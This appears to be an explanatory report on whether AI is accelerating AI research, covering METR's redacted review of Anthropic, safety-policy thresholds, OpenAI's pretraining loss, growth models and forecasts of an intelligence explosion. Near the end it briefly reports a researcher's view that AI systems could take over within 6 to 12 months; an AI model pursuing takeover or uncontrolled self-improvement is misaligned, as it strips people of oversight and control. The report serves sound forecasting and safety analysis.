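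If labor and experiment computation both double, progress doubles too, but doubling labor alone would raise it only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Labor would account for less than half of the increase, and AI provides only part of that labor.

This argument infers what Anthropic did from its likely incentives, and it fails if the growth of the company's experiment computation did not speed up. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part too. But the argument shows that an attribution of 80% can't rest on training computation alone.

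### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It let METR publish the main conclusions but removed most of the key evidence. METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the published version also omits the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the unredacted version.

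Outsiders can therefore redraw the AECI chart and argue about its slope, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80% figure. They also can't check METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers that finding one of the main results.

Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even with a full release, the size of the speedup might remain uncertain. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

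METR's process gives some reason to trust its judgment. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming a prior belief. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also points out that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

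### Anthropic's factor of two

Whether the true figure is just below or above two matters under Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company reaches that threshold when capabilities progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly be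 above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

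In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. But METR and the policy use different baselines. METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If part of METR's baseline period was slow, the factor under the policy would be smaller than 1.9. The plausible range, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to say with confidence whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

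### OpenAI's goals and ratings

OpenAI has published less about how much faster its researchers work. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Whether a system meets this goal depends on what an intern has to do. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They can therefore do part of an intern's work, but someone has to check it.

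OpenAI also gives its models a "High" rating for self-improvement. The company's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, defined this level in April 2025 as help comparable to giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires either full automation or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. "High" therefore covers a very wide range of speedups and does not show how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

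### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Better evidence on OpenAI's pace came on November 22, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes pretraining loss as a common basis for limits on AI development. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase before any reinforcement learning.

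Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the second rate, perplexity falls by about 14% per year instead of 2%.

With steady growth in computation and better methods, the loss should fall more and more slowly. Differentiating the loss curve L = E + k · C^(−α) gives

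rate of decline = α · g · (L − E),

where C is now effective compute and g is its yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. As L approaches E, the decline slows unless g rises. A decline seven times as steep therefore requires g to have risen more than sevenfold, as long as α stays the same.

The ratio of 7.1 partly reflects how slow the earlier period was, so it doesn't necessarily mean that research sped up dramatically. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from post-training and reasoning. If, for illustration, effective compute for pretraining grew by only 30% per year in that period, growth 7.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale would be a factor of 6.4 per year. That is less than the factor of nine from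 tripling both computation and efficiency each year.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for the change in slope that does not involve AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human ideas at once, and then used the larger computers it already had. The timing of the change roughly fits, and gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one.

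The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI says the held-out dataset is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that. Training on more code could lower the loss on a codebase without improving the model as much elsewhere.

Two capability indexes, including Epoch's, show no comparable break for OpenAI. In a research note of December 5, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which affects their benchmark scores but not their pretraining loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the reason, the sevenfold figure doesn't measure OpenAI's overall pace of progress.

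Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. On that timeline, AI's largest effect would come after the 2026 drop in loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, which includes much of what makes them useful as researchers.

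### Better designs or faster coding

Very little of the measured speedup can be traced to AI's own designs. The clearest case is AlphaEvolve's kernel work, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, equivalent to about three days of ordinary progress. Claude's kernels for a new AMD chip gave Anthropic more choice of hardware but did not make a model more capable. No leading laboratory has credited a released model's architecture, optimizer or loss function to a search by a language model.

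The evidence for general coding help is much broader. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. In such cases a person still comes up with the idea, and AI writes the code and often runs it. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life."

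Public data do not show how much of the speedup comes from coding help and how much from AI-designed improvements. The two overlap, since an agent that writes an experiment may also choose its settings or fix a slow kernel. Laboratories also have reason to keep successful new training recipes secret, whoever invented them, so the lack of public examples of AI-designed recipes is weak evidence that none exist. A laboratory could measure the split by recording whether a person or an AI proposed each change accepted into its main training program, which of them wrote the code, and how large a compute multiplier the change brought.

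## From faster research to faster progress: models and forecasts

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This finding doesn't show how much faster the researchers must be working to produce that improvement, or whether the pace will keep rising. A simple growth model connects these questions, and forecasters disagree mostly about which numbers to put into it.

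### How much uplift a doubled pace requires

On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is a sum:

growth of effective compute = growth of training computation + growth of multipliers.

Scores on capability indexes have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubled pace on such an index means that the sum has doubled. Suppose multipliers supplied a share s of past growth, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate. If the old total was 1, computation still contributes 1 − s, and multipliers must now contribute 1 + s to bring the total to 2. They therefore have to grow

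(1 + s) / s

times as fast as before, which is 3 times for s = 1/2 and 2.5 times for s = 2/3.

Cotra puts this factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so Cotra combines the two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with equal weights:

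research output = labor^(1/2) · experiment computation^(1/2).

If the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, speeding up progress by some factor requires multiplying research labor by the square of that factor. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a researcher uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The table shows how the answer changes with the two weights. The first row uses growth rates Cunningham and colleagues report, about 4.5 times per year for training computation and 3 times for multipliers. The last column uses 0.55 as the exponent of labor, an estimate Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

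| Share s from multipliers | Multipliers must grow faster by | Uplift needed, exponent 0.5 | Uplift needed, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 3.4 times | 11 | 9.1 |
| 0.50 | 3 times | 9 | 7.4 |
| 0.67 | 2.5 times | 6.3 | 5.3 |

Redwood Research estimated in April that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The model gives nearly the same result with an exponent of 0.55 and s = 2/3. Multipliers then grow 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast, and the total grows 1.76 times as fast.

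Cotra then adjusts for diminishing returns, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the formula from the NanoGPT speedrun, growth rate of A = R · A^(−β), research effort R has to grow in proportion to A^β to keep the growth rate constant. Hiring and new chips added enough effort to sustain the old pace but not a doubled one, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. Cotra estimates that, after several months at the doubled pace, the uplift needed today is about 10, but calls the figure very uncertain.

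The adjustment depends heavily on β. If β is zero, as METR found over a short stretch of the speedrun, no adjustment is needed. Suppose instead that β is 1, that multipliers and research effort both used to grow threefold per year, and that multipliers now grow 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The uplift would then have to grow 27-fold per year to hold the new pace, going from 6.3 to 10 in under two months. With returns that diminish this quickly, a doubled pace could not last long unless AI also kept getting much more useful to researchers.

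Cotra stresses that an uplift of 10 is worth more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one researcher. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, which is close but may be an overestimate. The requirement is also lower if AI caused only part of the speedup. AI alone would need to provide an uplift of roughly 4 to 6 to raise the pace 1.7-fold, before any adjustment for diminishing returns.

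### What Anthropic's code output implies

Kwa started from an input to research, the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output by the second quarter of 2026. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, that increase gives an uplift of 8^(1/2) ≈ 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. σ is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have a σ of 0, since an extra left shoe is useless by itself. Butter and margarine have a high σ. A Cobb-Douglas function has a σ of 1.

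Kwa found that an eightfold increase in code output gives nearly the same uplift estimate across a wide range of σ, although such estimates normally depend strongly on it. If code and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers move time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code means that coding became about 23 times faster at σ = 0.5. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of 4.8 times is enough at σ = 2. The two effects almost cancel when output has grown by about e², or 7.4 times.

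They no longer cancel at the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. The table applies Kwa's equations to both figures.

| σ | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The 3.7 figure is implausible because it requires people to code 550 times as fast. The 12.2 figure is right only if every extra line of code is as valuable as the old ones. Code output in the third quarter is therefore compatible with Cotra's estimate, but also with a much lower one.

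Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the estimate falls to about 2. On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding.

Kwa also guesses that research and development would double in speed at an uplift of about 3.5, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. This is lower than Cotra's 4 to 9 mainly because Kwa asks when research output doubles, while Cotra asks when total progress doubles, including the part from larger training runs. The estimates of actual uplift, 2.5 and 10, refer to different quarters, so if both are right, uplift quadrupled in about half a year.

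### When acceleration sustains itself

A large uplift alone does not keep progress accelerating. Suppose the number of chips and people stays fixed, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. Suppose also that AI gets better at research with each doubling. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

| Doubling | AI adds no effort | AI raises effort 1.2 times per doubling | AI raises effort 2 times per doubling |
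|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 13.5 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 20.3 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 30.4 | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 79 | 49 | 18 |

With a factor of 1.2, AI saves two and a half years, but progress still slows because effort grows more slowly than difficulty. With a factor of 2, effort grows faster than difficulty, and every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In practice, some limit would stop the process first, so the calculation shows how an acceleration starts but not how far it goes.

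Economists express the same condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a 1% increase in efficiency raises research effort by e percent and difficulty by β percent, acceleration sustains itself when

(1 − β) + e > 1,

or simply e > β. In the example β is 0.58, and e is 0.26 in the middle column and 1 in the last.

### How close the feedback is to the threshold

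*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues first released in July 2026 and revised in September, splits the condition into three factors that researchers might measure separately:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold per year, so the return is about 1. The third factor is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points when it grows tenfold. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7,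 so switching to it would have to make research 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point was ln(4)/16, or 0.087. This is probably too high, since the reported uplift is likely an overestimate and labor is only part of research effort. If labor counts for half, the gain drops to about 4%.

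The 9% is an average over more than a year, though, and the gain per point is probably rising. Staff estimates of uplift tripled from 4 in March to about 12 in October 2026. If those estimates are accurate, the recent gain would be above 15% per point as long as the models in use improved by less than about seven points in that time. If labor counts for half of research effort, that threshold falls to about 3.6 points.

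The return to research is also uncertain. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Patel (2026) adds in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day each to over $7,000 during the summer. If research effort now grows much faster than before and efficiency does not keep up, the return falls below 1 and the threshold rises.

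Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gave a more optimistic estimate of the return to research effort. It found that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. If so, progress would accelerate even on a fixed number of chips once AI could do all the research. But the report measured effort by the number of human researchers. The chips available for experiments also grew, and attributing the resulting progress to researchers overstates the return to research.

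### Whether computation is the bottleneck

AI can quickly add a great deal of research labor, but it can't add chips as quickly. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on a speedup was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued for chips, so abundant labor would not help enormously.

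How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers, with the number of chips fixed. Better algorithms let more copies run on those chips. They write the growth rate of efficiency as F^λ · A^(−β), where F combines labor and computation, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. An explosion then requires:

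| σ between labor and computation | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | λ · (labor's weight in F) > β | Labor's contribution outpaces rising difficulty |
| Above 1 | λ > β | All research effort outpaces rising difficulty |

Whitfill and Wu consider the first condition fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion without AI. A σ below 1 would therefore make an explosion unlikely as long as the number of chips is fixed.

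To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. The size of this response gives σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that computation and labor can easily substitute for each other.

But frontier models were growing too, so a realistic experiment needed more computation each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting frontier-sized experiments instead of raw computation. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages. This time σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that labor can hardly replace experiments.

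The second version describes the problem more realistically, but its data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. With a constant ratio, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the data can't show how laboratories would respond to a change. Training computation also appears on both sides of the equation, which explains part of the close fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments, compared with the 25% implied by the assumed ratio.

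Several other arguments suggest that computation limits progress less than a σ near zero implies. More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run both more automated researchers and more experiments with the same computation. If doubling efficiency doubles both, neither limits the other, and the condition becomes λ > β even when σ is low. This argument holds only if the laboratory stops making its models larger, because otherwise each frontier-sized experiment needs more and more computation. It also does not account for improvements that appear only at larger scale.

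A few years ago, a laboratory with a hundredth of today's chips would presumably still have gained from more researchers. If so, today's laboratories can add a lot of labor per chip before more labor stops helping, unless larger models have raised their need for chips just as much.

Better researchers may also need fewer experiments, but the model doesn't account for this because it treats all labor as equal. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computation. This is direct evidence that skill can replace some computation, though only in experiments that fit on a single chip.

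Time is another limit, because some steps have to follow others. A million copies of an AI researcher can't analyze a six-hour experiment until it finishes. Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. These limits correspond to a low λ in the table above.

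### Other weak links in the feedback loop

If AI improves only some parts of an algorithm, those parts' share of the total compute limits the gain, just as a kernel's share of the running time limits the gain from speeding up the kernel. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues set capability equal to min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing unless T also rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past innovations gained value with scale, which is some evidence for this idea. But that could also be because people building large models looked for methods that suited them.

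A shortage of good training data could slow progress in a similar way. AI could also get better at the well-specified optimization involved in AI research without improving as much at other work. The loop could then sustain itself with little effect on the wider economy. METR's twofold figure covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule this out.

In a METR note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill write that they do not find the case for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

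Progress can also speed up without a self-sustaining loop, because the number of chips is not fixed in practice. Kwa calculates that tripling computation each year by itself raises research effort 1.6-fold per year. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Revenue from better models pays for some of those chips, which adds a slower feedback loop through the economy. Local opposition to data centers can interrupt this loop. It stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first quarter of 2026.

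### Forecasts of rapid acceleration

Before the recent data, forecasters considered a large acceleration unlikely. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong prediction record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

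Cotra regards METR's assessment of Anthropic as the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She writes that "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." The forecast depends on whether acceleration compounds, which is the condition e > β. If it does, Anthropic's index should rise faster in 2027 than in 2026, even without faster growth in chips. If the index kept rising at twice the old rate while researchers' uplift kept growing, diminishing returns would be canceling the gains.

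The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast after the same assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human team in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest AI progress among them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

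They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
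| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The methods rely on overlapping data from one company, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR's estimate or the staff's reports are too high, several dates shift together. The last method also keeps only the most extreme runs of the group's model, because even the fastest version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and when an uncertain measurement conflicts with a model's prediction, the true value often lies between them. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

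Research taste is the parameter to watch for this forecast. In TasteVal, models' final scores relative to the experts' improved much more slowly than the speed at which models matched the experts. The straight-line forecast would look more plausible if final scores started to catch up, and less plausible if models kept getting faster at reaching the same results.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Patel points to mathematics, where AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours even though it cannot pose deep questions of its own. Patel thinks such problem-solving is worth even more in AI research, because mathematicians care about understanding, while a laboratory mainly wants a training recipe that works. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have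 invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas.

The comparison works well for kernels but less well for architectures. A computer can check a proof quickly, but it may take an expensive run to show whether a new training method is useful. Agents have also recombined known parts in many architecture searches, so far with modest gains. The closest test of Patel's claim is InnovationEval, in which agents fell far short of a method that people had found. If agents regularly matched such methods without having seen them, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

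In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small changes in an exponential rate shift the dates a lot. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

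### Forecasts of a slower path

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote a 2024 study of how research effort turns into ideas, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives the explosion more than a 50% chance, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two agree that this difference is not huge and that either figure calls for serious preparation. Erdil's estimate would rise from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't.

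Comparing their predictions for 2027 with what happens will provide some of that evidence. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If those abilities arrived but research still needed people, the outcome would be much closer to Erdil's forecast.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Forecasters often convert ECI scores into the length of task a model can complete. At an 80% success rate, the resulting task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. The *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

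A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. METR's original 2025 study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. If performance on real work improved at that rate, it would lag the benchmarks by about 35 months, or by about 20 months at the more recent rate of one doubling every four months. Either lag would delay full automation without preventing a rapid acceleration later. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Several more months of internal data could show whether the gap is closing or still widening.

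Epoch AI's measurements do not settle the matter. The acceleration it reported in April came with the shift to reasoning models. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, which Bogaart and colleagues note is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. A single score above the trend does not show whether AI's own research caused the improvement, or whether the next models will improve faster still.

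The laboratories could supply better evidence on the parameters behind these forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To measure σ, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more labor and others more chips. Because that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.
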